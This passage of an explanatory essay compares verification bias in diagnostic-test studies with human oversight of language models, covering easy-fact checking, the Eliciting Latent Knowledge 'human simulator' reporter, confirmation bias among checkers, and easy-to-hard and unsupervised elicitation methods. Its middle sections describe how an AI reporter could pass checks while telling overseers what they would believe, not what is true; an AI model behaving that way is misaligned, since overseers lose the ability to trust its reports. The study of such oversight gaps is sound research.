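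Such large corrections depend on very few patients. The main finding of *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (2008) is that the methods are inadequate when there are few false negatives, meaning diseased patients who tested negative. In its hypothetical example, 100 people have abnormal scans, and biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers. Another 400 have normal scans, and biopsies of 40 find five cancers. Each of those five counts as ten because only a tenth of the people with normal scans had biopsies, and the corrected sensitivity is 57%. It would be 69% with three cancers instead of five, and 49% with seven.

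### When doctors act on symptoms nobody recorded

The correction assumes that the diagnoses are missing at random (MAR) given the scan result. Doctors may verify positive scans far more often than negative ones, but among patients with the same result, those verified must be as likely to have the disease as those not verified.

Suppose a patient has a clear scan but is jaundiced and losing weight. The doctor will probably order a biopsy anyway, and patients like this are more likely to be ill than others with clear scans. If the study didn't record the symptoms, the correction will treat the verified negatives as typical of all negatives and overestimate how many diseased patients the scan missed.

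In the liver data, a third of the verified negatives had the disease. If only a tenth of the 140 unverified negatives had it, the scan would have missed 41 diseased patients instead of 74. With the figures for positive scans unchanged, the sensitivity would be 0.90 and the specificity 0.78.

If the researchers did record the symptoms, they can apply the correction separately to each group of patients with the same scan result and symptoms. De Groot and colleagues recommend recording as much as possible about what might have influenced the doctors, but add that nobody can test from the data whether the recorded information is enough. Alonzo describes regression models that can test MAR when a study has several tests or additional patient characteristics, but as with other tests of MAR, the result depends on the assumed model.

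The naive figures for the liver scan could be correct. Suppose doctors judged so well from symptoms that they verified 72% of diseased patients and 29% of healthy ones, whatever the scan showed. Within each group, the verified patients would then be a fair sample, so the true sensitivity and specificity would equal the naive figures of 0.895 and 0.628. These verification rates reproduce every number in the table. One of the models that Rochani and colleagues propose for data missing not at random (MNAR) makes this assumption. Its correction factors cancel out of the sensitivity, leaving the naive estimate.

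The liver data are therefore equally consistent with doctors looking only at the scan and with doctors ignoring it.

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who doesn't want to choose between such accounts can work out every answer the data allow. The sensitivity is lowest if none of the 166 unverified positives had the disease and all of the 140 unverified negatives did. It is highest in the reverse case:

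$$
\frac{231}{231+27+140}=0.58,\qquad \frac{231+166}{231+166+27}=0.94.
$$

The lowest and highest possible sensitivities come from assuming opposite disease status for the unverified patients who tested positive and those who tested negative. Assuming all 306 unverified patients are diseased gives a sensitivity of 0.70, and assuming all are healthy gives 0.895, so using only those two cases would make the range look much too narrow.

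Each row of the next table is a possible set of true diagnoses for the unverified patients. The third row uses Zhou's extension of the Begg and Greenes method, which Arifin and Yusof (2025) describe in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*. The analyst supplies the ratio of a diseased patient's chance of verification to that of a healthy patient with the same test result. This ratio is rarely known, so analysts usually try a range of values.

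| Assumption | Diseased among 166 unverified positives | Diseased among 140 unverified negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable to the scan | 0 | 140 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Verification depends only on the scan | 146 | 47 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Diseased patients twice as likely to be verified, given the scan | 105 | 17 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Verification depends only on the disease | 89 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
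| Most favourable to the scan | 166 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

In the first row, 79% of healthy patients have a positive scan but only 58% of diseased patients do, so the scan would be worse than chance. This is medically implausible, but ruling it out takes knowledge that isn't in the table. The bounds also leave out sampling error, which would widen the range.

The economist Charles Manski developed this reasoning into a general approach called partial identification, which means working out what the data imply before adding assumptions that the data cannot test. *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (Kosinski and Barnhart, 2003) applies the same idea to verification bias. It plots all the pairs of sensitivity and specificity that fit the data and calls the result the test ignorance region.

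The region can rule out pairs of sensitivity and specificity that the separate ranges would allow. For Alonzo's heart test, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.83 and the specificity anywhere from 0.26 to 0.98. The naive estimates, 0.741 and 0.650, each fall within their range, but Alonzo shows that the pair lies outside the region, because no set of diagnoses for the unverified patients could produce both values.

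Some researchers now report bounds alongside a correction. *Diagnostic Performance of 99mTc-MAG3 Renal Scintigraphy* (2026), a study of a scan for problems in transplanted kidneys, gives a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of 63.8% after the Begg and Greenes correction. Its extreme-case bounds are 77.8% to 96.6% for sensitivity and 29.2% to 76.9% for specificity. The sensitivity therefore stays fairly high under any assumption about the unverified patients, but the specificity could be far below the corrected estimate.

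All these calculations treat the gold standard as perfect. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, drops that assumption too and derives the narrowest possible bounds when the reference test makes mistakes. These bounds can still be very informative, as they are for a rapid COVID-19 test.

### How common the bias is

Verification bias is common in published studies. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a recent review of tests for thyroid nodules, found that verification bias was the most frequent source of bias in the studies it covered. Tissue results were generally available only for nodules that surgeons had removed, and the studies left out patients whom doctors had chosen to monitor instead, most of whom probably had benign nodules.

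*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites two older reviews. One found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and the other found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies*, a 2022 review of studies of depression questionnaires, found that 76% of the studies did not adequately report how researchers dealt with missing results.

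Some researchers try to avoid the gaps by giving patients who test negative an easier check. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive had an X-ray, and those who tested negative got a follow-up phone call. But a phone call can miss a fracture that an X-ray would show. Some of the negatives, 181 in all, did have an X-ray. When de Groot and colleagues used those patients to correct the results, the share of negatives who had no fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. This correction also relies on the 181 being typical of all the negatives.

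### Verifying negatives at random

A more reliable solution is to verify a random sample of the negatives. In a hypothetical study by Alonzo, 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of them have the disease. Doctors verify all 170 positives and find that 80 have the disease. They also verify 83 of the 830 negatives and find that two have it. The naive sensitivity is 80/82, or 98%, and the naive specificity is 81/171, or 47%.

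If the researchers drew the 83 people at random, each represents ten. The two missed cases become 20 and the 81 correct negatives become 810, which gives the true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. This is the same arithmetic as the Begg and Greenes correction, but random selection guarantees that verification doesn't depend on symptoms, recorded or not. If Drum and Christacopoulos's 344 verified patients had been drawn at random within each scan result, the interval from 0.788 to 0.884 would need no further assumption about who was verified.

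Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, develop this design for software that searches health records for patients with a particular condition. Here the gold standard is a clinician reading the patient's chart. Clinicians review every patient the software flags and a random sample of the rest. If they find *c* missed cases among *m* sampled charts, out of *N*₋ unflagged patients, the estimated total of missed cases is *cN*₋/*m*. With *a* true cases among the flagged patients, the estimated sensitivity is

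$$
\frac{a}{a+cN_-/m}.
$$

The researchers can also calculate in advance how many charts they need for a given precision. The estimated share of missed cases among the unflagged patients, *p* = *c*/*m*, has an estimated variance of

$$
\left(1-\frac{m}{N_-}\right)\frac{p(1-p)}{m-1},
$$

which falls to zero as the sample grows to include everyone.

In simulations, the design had much less bias than the naive analysis, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Tang and colleagues also applied it to software that detects when breast cancer has returned. They used the records of 3,336 patients and reviewed 125 to 175 charts of unflagged patients for each outcome.

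A random sample can still contain too few missed cases. If the software missed 30 cases among 3,000 unflagged patients, a sample of 150 would have about a 21% chance of containing none of them, which would make the estimated sensitivity 100%. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest an optional second stage. If a random pilot sample shows that missed cases are concentrated among patients the software scored as higher risk, clinicians review more charts from that group and weight the results accordingly. In simulations, this improved precision when the risk scores were informative but helped little when they were not.

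Researchers can verify randomly chosen cases when the gold standard mostly takes time, as with reading a chart or checking an AI system's answer. But a liver biopsy or an angiogram can injure a patient who has no medical need for it. In the PET example, verifying the negatives is impossible because a clear scan shows no place to biopsy. Positivity then fails, and without a random sample or some outside estimate of how many cancers the scan missed, the scan's sensitivity could be anything from nearly zero to 100%.

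## People who check only the facts they find easy

A language model can produce far more answers than people have time to check. One proposal for supervising language models resembles matrix completion. People verify a few answers, and logical consistency is used to infer whether the others are correct. If someone confirms that Paris is north of Madrid, nobody has to check that Madrid is south of Paris.

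The result depends on which answers people check, as it did with the medical tests that doctors verified mostly when positive. People may check mainly the facts they find easy, while they most need help with the hard ones.

### Carrying a few verdicts to many answers

Researchers have built several versions of the consistency step. *BeliefBank* (2021) stores a model's true-or-false answers and uses a program called a constraint solver to fix answers that contradict each other. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) starts from facts assumed to be true and trains the model to follow rules such as "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal".

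Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, come closest to the full proposal. When the starting statements come from a trusted source, their method has four steps:

1. Mark the trusted statements as true.
2. Prompt the model to write further statements that each trusted one implies or contradicts.
3. Label the implied statements true and the contradicted ones false.
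4. Train the model on all these labels.

They tested it with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on claims about people, places and things. Ordinary training on 20 verified claims gave 77.2% accuracy. Adding the implied and contradicted statements raised it to 80.6%, or 81.7% when the model also double-checked each implication. These gains are smaller than the variation between runs of ordinary training, about 5 points.

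The proposal translates into the terms of matrix completion as follows.

| Table of ratings | Collection of facts |
|---|---|
| Entry | Statement that is either true or false |
| Observed entry | Verified fact, meaning a statement whose truth a person has checked |
| Propensity | Chance that someone checks the statement, which is higher for easy ones |
| Positivity | Every statement has some chance of being checked |
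| Low rank | Logical consistency |

The analogy is weakest in the last row. A low-rank model describes every row of the ratings table with the same few traits, so each rating gives information about the whole table. But logic connects two statements only if one bears on the other, and many pairs of facts are unrelated.

### Six statements in two groups

Take three familiar statements and three unfamiliar ones about a pair of proteins. Proteins lose their folded shape when they get hot enough.

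| Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Paris is north of Madrid. | Protein X unfolds at a higher temperature than protein Y. |
| Madrid is south of Paris. | Protein Y unfolds at a lower temperature than protein X. |
| Paris has a more northerly latitude than Madrid. | If both proteins warm up together, Y unfolds first. |

In each column, the three statements imply one another, so they are either all true or all false. No statement in one column implies anything about the statements in the other.

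Six statements have 2⁶ = 64 possible labellings, and consistency reduces these to four. Confirming on a map that Paris is north of Madrid settles the whole first column and leaves two labellings, one in which the protein statements are all true and one in which they are all false. Checking the other two statements about Paris, or a thousand more facts about European cities, doesn't help. A single laboratory measurement would settle the second column.

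More generally, if the statements form *g* separate groups like these and people have checked at least one statement in *v* of them, 2^(*g*−*v*) consistent labellings remain. Checking more statements in the same groups doesn't reduce that number. Similarly, matrix completion can't infer the tastes of a listener who has rated nothing.

Real implications often hold in only one direction, so a verdict on one fact settles fewer other facts than in this example. Confirming that something is a flower shows that it is mortal, but not the other way around.

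A program still has to choose a label for the proteins. When Akyürek and colleagues have no trusted statements, they use the model's own confidence. For each labelling *T* that respects the implications and contradictions, they multiply the probabilities the model gives to the individual labels, and they keep the labelling with the largest product:

$$
T^*=\arg\max_{T\ \text{consistent}}\ \prod_j p(t_j\mid r_j),
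$$

where *t_j* is the label, true or false, of statement *r_j*. If the model gives the three protein statements probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 of being true, the product is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072 for "all true" and 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.168 for "all false". The method picks "all false". If the statements are in fact true, the model had one of the three right before this step and has none right afterwards.

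An algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) would make the same choice more simply. It finds the most confident label in each group, here "false" at 0.7, and changes the others to match.

Confidence is often a good guide. In the experiment with Llama-2-7B, starting from the model's own statements gave an accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 77.5% without the consistency step. But the improvement came from what the model had already learned, and the labels weren't based on human judgments. *SymStep* (2026), a system in which a language model solves logic puzzles one deduction at a time, has the same limitation. It rejects any deduction that contradicts earlier ones, but according to the paper, a made-up claim can pass if it is consistent with them.

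### A truthful reporter and one that imitates people

The two labellings of the protein statements are more worrying if one of them matches what people would believe. Perhaps Y comes from a bacterium that lives in hot springs, so most people would wrongly guess that Y withstands more heat. A model that predicts human opinion would then call all three protein statements false. Its answers would be consistent with each other and would agree with every check of the facts about Paris.

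Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the general form of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible course of action, and its owners choose one whose predicted footage looks good. But the footage would also look good if a thief had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

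To guard against this, the owners train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it only on simple scenes, where people can be confident of the right answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully about complicated ones.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. The report calls one the direct translator, because it puts what the predictor has worked out about the building into human terms. The other, the human simulator, answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. If the camera shows a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

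Write *t*(*x*) for the true answer to question *x*, *h*(*x*) for the answer a person would believe, and *E* for the set of questions people check. A person's verdict is what that person believes, so training counts a reporter *r* as wrong whenever it differs from *h*:

$$
L(r)=\sum_{x\in E}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x)\neq h(x)\big].
$$

The human simulator answers *h*(*x*), so its error count is always zero. If the predictor has worked out what happened, the direct translator answers *t*(*x*), so its error count is the number of checked questions that people got wrong. If people check only questions they judge correctly, both counts are zero, however many questions they check. If they make even one mistake, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake.

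The hypothetical listener's two worlds also fitted the same observed ratings and differed only in the missing ones. Knowing the propensities was enough to tell those worlds apart, but it would not be enough here, because an error count of zero is still zero after weighting.

Christiano and colleagues considered collecting better labels. In one proposal, a person operates the building's machinery, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the scene truthfully. The operator knows about the trick, so a reporter that imitates the onlookers will now make mistakes in training. But training would not rule out another bad reporter, which draws the best conclusion it can using only concepts people have. It would detect every trick a human operator could devise, but miss one that relied on physics nobody understands. They also considered labels from people with AI assistants and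 found similar gaps.

The authors were looking for a training method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a method as soon as they could describe one plausible way for it to fail. They prove that easy checks cannot rule out the human simulator, but they do not estimate how often training would produce one.

### Thirty checks chosen by lottery

Random checks of hard facts can separate the two reporters. If the reporters differ on 10% of the hard facts, each random check has a 10% chance of landing on one where they differ. A correct verdict there exposes the human simulator. The probability that 30 independent checks all miss is

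$$
0.9^{30}\approx 0.04.
$$

Ten thousand checks of facts on which the reporters agree would miss the difference with certainty.

The number of checks needed depends on how often the reporters differ, and hardly at all on how many hard facts there are. If they differ on only 1% of the hard facts, 30 random checks have about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of finding no difference, and it takes about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. Random checks therefore catch common errors but will probably miss rare ones, including a single disastrous one.

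The lottery also has to cover all the hard facts. Suppose the checkers can't reach a verdict on half of the facts they draw, and replace those with others. If the two reporters differ only on facts of that kind, the remaining checks won't distinguish them. The checks will also miss the trick that relies on unknown physics. Facts that nobody can verify have zero propensity, even if they are drawn at random.

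### Verdicts that lean towards what people believe

The 4% figure depends on the verdicts being correct. But people are most likely to be wrong about the facts where human belief differs from the truth, and only those facts can distinguish the reporters.

Suppose the reporters differ on 10% of hard facts, and checkers side with the common belief on 80% of those. Of 1,000 random checks, about 100 will land on disputed facts, and checkers will agree with the human simulator on about 80 of them and with the direct translator on about 20. If the checkers are right about everything else, the direct translator will score 92% and the human simulator 98%. More checks of this quality would only make the wrong choice look more certain. The direct translator scores higher only if checkers are right more than half the time on the disputed facts.

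In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured how well people judge hard answers from a model they know to be right most of the time. The questions covered law, medicine or surgery, and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, first alone and then after a conversation with a model that was right on three of the four. They took about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75%. Half of the participants also read arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

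The second study let participants put in much more effort. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

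People's research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Paying later participants a bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of an answer made people more confident in the whole answer. This would be a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

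Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, with 73% accuracy. That group is too small for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that checkers could reach their own verdict first with little loss of accuracy. Hiding the answer may not remove the bias completely, because people who trust a model may guess what it would have said. The models in both studies date from 2023, and the participants were not experts in the subjects.

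### Which claims people choose to check

Professional fact-checkers choose claims partly for how easy they are to check. Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analysed 3,154 articles from more than 20 organisations in eight countries. Fact-checkers required that a claim be spreading widely, that it be of a kind anyone could verify, and that enough data and resources be available to check it. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) notes that many governments publish no reliable official statistics, which makes some numerical claims virtually impossible to verify.

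What fact-checkers check and publish also depends on how accurate the claim is. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, says it considers how wrong or misleading a claim is, among other things. According to *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020), FactCheck.org does not mark the claims it finds well supported, so readers cannot tell them from claims that nobody checked. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) therefore warns against drawing general conclusions from published fact-checks.

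Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured how much the choice of claims matters. They randomly sampled 10% of the requests in January and February 2026 in which users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether a post was true. After removing deleted posts and replies, they had 29,294 posts. They compared Grok's verdicts with those in Community Notes, which volunteers write about posts they choose, and in about 118,000 professional fact-checks from 39 organisations.

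| Source of the verdicts | Who chose the claims | Share judged true or not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Users who asked about a post | 51.4% |
| Community Notes on the same posts | Volunteers | 27.3% |
| Professional fact-checks | Fact-checkers | 8.0% |

The comparison between Grok and Community Notes is more informative because it covers the same posts. The professional fact-checks cover different claims and go back to 1995. One organisation in that collection, Wisconsin Watch, answers questions from readers, and 73.7% of its verdicts were "true".

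These figures rely on Grok's verdicts being correct. In a test on 600 requests, a second AI system agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, counting only those it could resolve. The posts users ask about are also not a representative sample, since people ask about posts they doubt.

The notes displayed on X are a still more selective record. Volunteers can state in a note that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent such notes from being displayed. They wrote 2,981 of these notes on the posts in the study, and none appeared. The propensity of an "accurate" verdict is therefore zero among displayed notes.

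Reviewers of AI tests also leave difficult items unchecked. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of extremely hard questions for testing AI systems, with answers supplied by the experts who wrote them. Reviewers did not have to verify the reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes, and they could mark a question "Unsure". Experts who later audited samples of the questions disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. These figures don't separate fully checked questions from the rest, so they don't show how much of the error came from skipped checks.

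### What could rescue the easy checks

Checking only the easy statements does less harm if familiar and unfamiliar statements are equally likely to be true, because the share of true statements among the checked ones is then a fair estimate for all of them. A model's answers are unlikely to meet this condition. Akyürek and colleagues assume in their theory that a model is more likely to be right about questions that came up often in its training text, and people probably find many of those questions easier to check too. Even if familiarity and accuracy were unrelated, the checks would give only the overall share of true statements, and the three protein statements would still have two consistent labellings.

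If the analyst records how familiar each question is, the Begg and Greenes correction for medical tests can also fix the estimate of average accuracy. Suppose a model answers 600 familiar questions with 95% accuracy and 400 unfamiliar ones with 60% accuracy, so its overall accuracy is 81%. People check half of the familiar answers and find 285 of 300 correct, but they check only 20 of the unfamiliar ones and find 12 correct. The naive estimate is 297/320, or 93%. Weighting each group's checked accuracy by its share of all the questions gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81, which matches the true overall accuracy.

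The weighted estimate needs some checks in every group, and the checked answers have to be typical of their group. If people checked no unfamiliar answers, the overall accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. If they checked the 20 unfamiliar answers that were easiest to look up and found 18 correct, the weighted estimate would be 93%, no better than the naive one.

The data from X suggest that broad categories will not be enough. Wack and Warren sorted the posts into ten named topics, such as sports and health, plus a group for the rest. Within every topic, posts that Grok judged false were more likely to have a displayed note than posts it judged true, a difference that weighting by topic would not remove. The display rule and the volunteers' choices both contributed to this difference. Across all topics, volunteers wrote notes calling the post misleading on 25.4% of the posts Grok judged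 false and on 10.0% of those it judged true.

Checking easy facts can still help with hard ones if the two share structure. A general rule linking a protein's chemical make-up to the temperature at which it unfolds would connect unfamiliar proteins to well-studied ones, so checks of the well-studied ones would provide evidence about X and Y. But checks of familiar proteins alone cannot establish that the rule holds for unfamiliar ones. The rank condition from panel data applies here too, so whatever matters among the hard facts must also show up among the easy ones. The gap between truth and human belief fails that condition by construction, because it is zero on every fact that people judge correctly.

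A trained model might still be truthful if truthful answers are simpler for it to produce than imitations of people. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight. The predictor already has to represent what is happening in the building to predict the footage, and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer questions. Since the two reporters score the same on the easy checks, the preference for the truthful one would then come from how the model learns.

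## Language models trained on easy labels and tested on hard questions

Researchers can test whether training on easy questions leads to truthful answers on hard ones. They take questions with known answers, withhold the answers to the hard ones during training, and check how well the model answers those.

Two families of methods are meant to work without labels for hard questions. Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model on questions that people can label and relies on the training to carry over to the hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels and searches for answers that are consistent with one another, or that the model can predict from one another, on the assumption that the true answers will have this property. In terms of matrix completion, easy-to-hard generalization uses only the easy entries, so positivity fails because the hard entries have no chance of being observed.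 Unsupervised elicitation depends entirely on structure, since it uses no observed entries.

### School, college and competition questions

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that easy labels were often nearly as useful as hard ones. They defined difficulty mostly by human standards, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps.

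| Questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| Science and mathematics exams (MMLU) | High school | College |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 1 or 2 steps | 4 or 5 steps |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

In the main experiment, they gave Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, a prompt with eight or ten solved examples, either all easy or all hard, and tested it on hard questions. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

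$$
\text{gap recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{easy}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}}-A_{\text{none}}},
$$

where each *A* is the accuracy on hard questions after easy, hard or no examples. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

Training on easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on every human measure of difficulty. Easy labels can even work better than hard ones if hard questions are more difficult to label correctly. On the exam questions, a simple classifier did better when trained on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong than on hard questions with 20% wrong.

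The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college questions, training on grade 8 examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on grade 3 examples recovered 57%. Full recovery would mean that easy labels help as much as hard ones, but the model could still get most of the hard questions wrong.

Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, which is plausible because ten school questions cannot teach college physics. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions and were recalling the answers.

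In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) started from the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Only the easy problems came with solutions. They trained an evaluator, also called a reward model, on these solutions, then used it to score another model's attempts at problems of every level.

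A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of 500 test problems when the evaluator weighed 1,024 attempts at each one. Without an evaluator, taking the most common of 256 answers gave at most 46.0% for a model of that size trained on easy problems. Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that score well. This model solved 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model trained on all five levels.

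These figures cover problems of all difficulty levels. For the smaller model, most of the improvement from reinforcement learning was on easy problems.

| Training data | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 28.2% | 45.4% | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath | 44.1% | 53.8% | 14.9% | 16.0% |

About half of the 500 problems are hard, so the gain from 14.9% to 16.0% is about three problems. Training with a different reinforcement learning method also gave 16.0% when it used only easy problems, but 10.7% when it used all the problems. Reranking a model's attempts was more promising, since Sun and colleagues found it helped more on hard problems than on easy ones.

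### Hard for people or hard for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute these optimistic results. They estimated how hard each question is for language models, using the scores of thousands of models on six sets of questions. Their method comes from educational testing and gives the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

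$$
\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}},
$$

where θ*_j* is the model's ability and β*_i* is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on questions of similar difficulty to the training questions. When the test questions were much easier or harder, the models sometimes did worse than before training.

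The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups defined difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, correlated little with difficulty for models. If so, many questions that people find easy to label are hard for models, and labels chosen for human convenience could still cover much of the range of difficulty for models. But the two kinds of difficulty are somewhat related, since Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as questions got harder by each of their measures.

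The two studies also make different comparisons. Hase and colleagues asked whether easy labels help as much as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues asked whether training on one difficulty level improves on a model that can already follow instructions.

Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that models trained mostly on easy examples struggle with harder ones, and that adding hard examples at key stages can help considerably. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that average scores differed by less than two points between training on grade-school problems and training on very hard ones. But a teacher model supervised the student model's attempts, so the supervision did not depend on people being able to label the problems.

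### Answers that predict one another

Unsupervised elicitation avoids the choice of what to label. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels with a high score on

$$
U=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\big)-I,
$$

where *y_i* is the label of question *x_i*, *P* is the model's probability for that label and *I* counts contradictions. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the model can infer each label from the rest. The search has four steps:

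1. Give random labels to a few questions, usually eight.
2. Pick another question and give it the label the model considers most probable in light of the other labels.
3. Repair any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, keep it only with some probability, which is lower for larger falls and later in the search.

The search repeats steps 2 to 4, and the researchers then train the model on the resulting labels. Mutual predictability alone can produce useless labels, such as "true" for every claim, because identical labels are easy to predict. The rule against contradictions prevents this, because two different answers to the same mathematics problem, for example, cannot both be right.

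The penalty for contradictions is small. With α at its starting value of 50, lowering one label's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the score by about 6 points, while a contradictory pair reduces it by 2. This is why the algorithm needs the separate repair in step 3.

The researchers tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models on several judgments.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with reference labels |
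|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a word problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from one person each) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People were right about the blog posts only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been unreliable. The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant performed as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

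Good human labels still had an advantage in some cases. A reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on 5,000 labelled comparisons did better on average than its ICM counterpart. It reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most reward models were close to guessing.

The researchers also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined a user who likes poems about the sun and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method can recover only salient concepts, meaning those prominent in what the model has already learned, and it cannot check whether the most salient concept is the one the user wants.

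### When something is more salient than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both families under less favourable conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used Llama 3.1 models that had not been trained as assistants and had them judge each claim without first writing out any reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model did the first two tests on mathematics, and the 70-billion-parameter model did the last.

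Bootstrapped prompting, the most important of the methods that used prompts, repeatedly labels examples and feeds the labels back into the prompt. Its labels are about as accurate as ICM's, and it uses much less compute.

Other methods used linear probes, which look for a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each claim, the researchers recorded the activations once with "True" added and once with "False" added, then subtracted the average for each ending. If φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the results, the probe's score for the claim is

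$$
w^{\top}(\phi^{+}-\phi^{-}),
$$

where *w* is the direction. The easy-to-hard probe learned *w* from labelled statements that one number is larger than another. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) used no labels and chose *w* so that the two versions of each claim received confident, opposite values. A third probe used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the pairs varied most.

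An unsupervised probe can separate claims into two groups without showing which group is true. Canavan and colleagues chose whichever labeling of the groups scored better against the correct answers. This gave the unsupervised probes some help that they could not get on questions nobody can answer.

The first test used pairs of solutions to grade-school word problems, one right and one wrong, with a misleading feature added to one of the two, chosen at random. The feature therefore gave no information about which solution was right.

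- In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as the chosen solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- In another, the chosen solution had extra punctuation. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- In a third, the chosen solution was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

Naturally occurring features caused similar problems. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the labels from every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

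### Unbalanced and unanswerable questions

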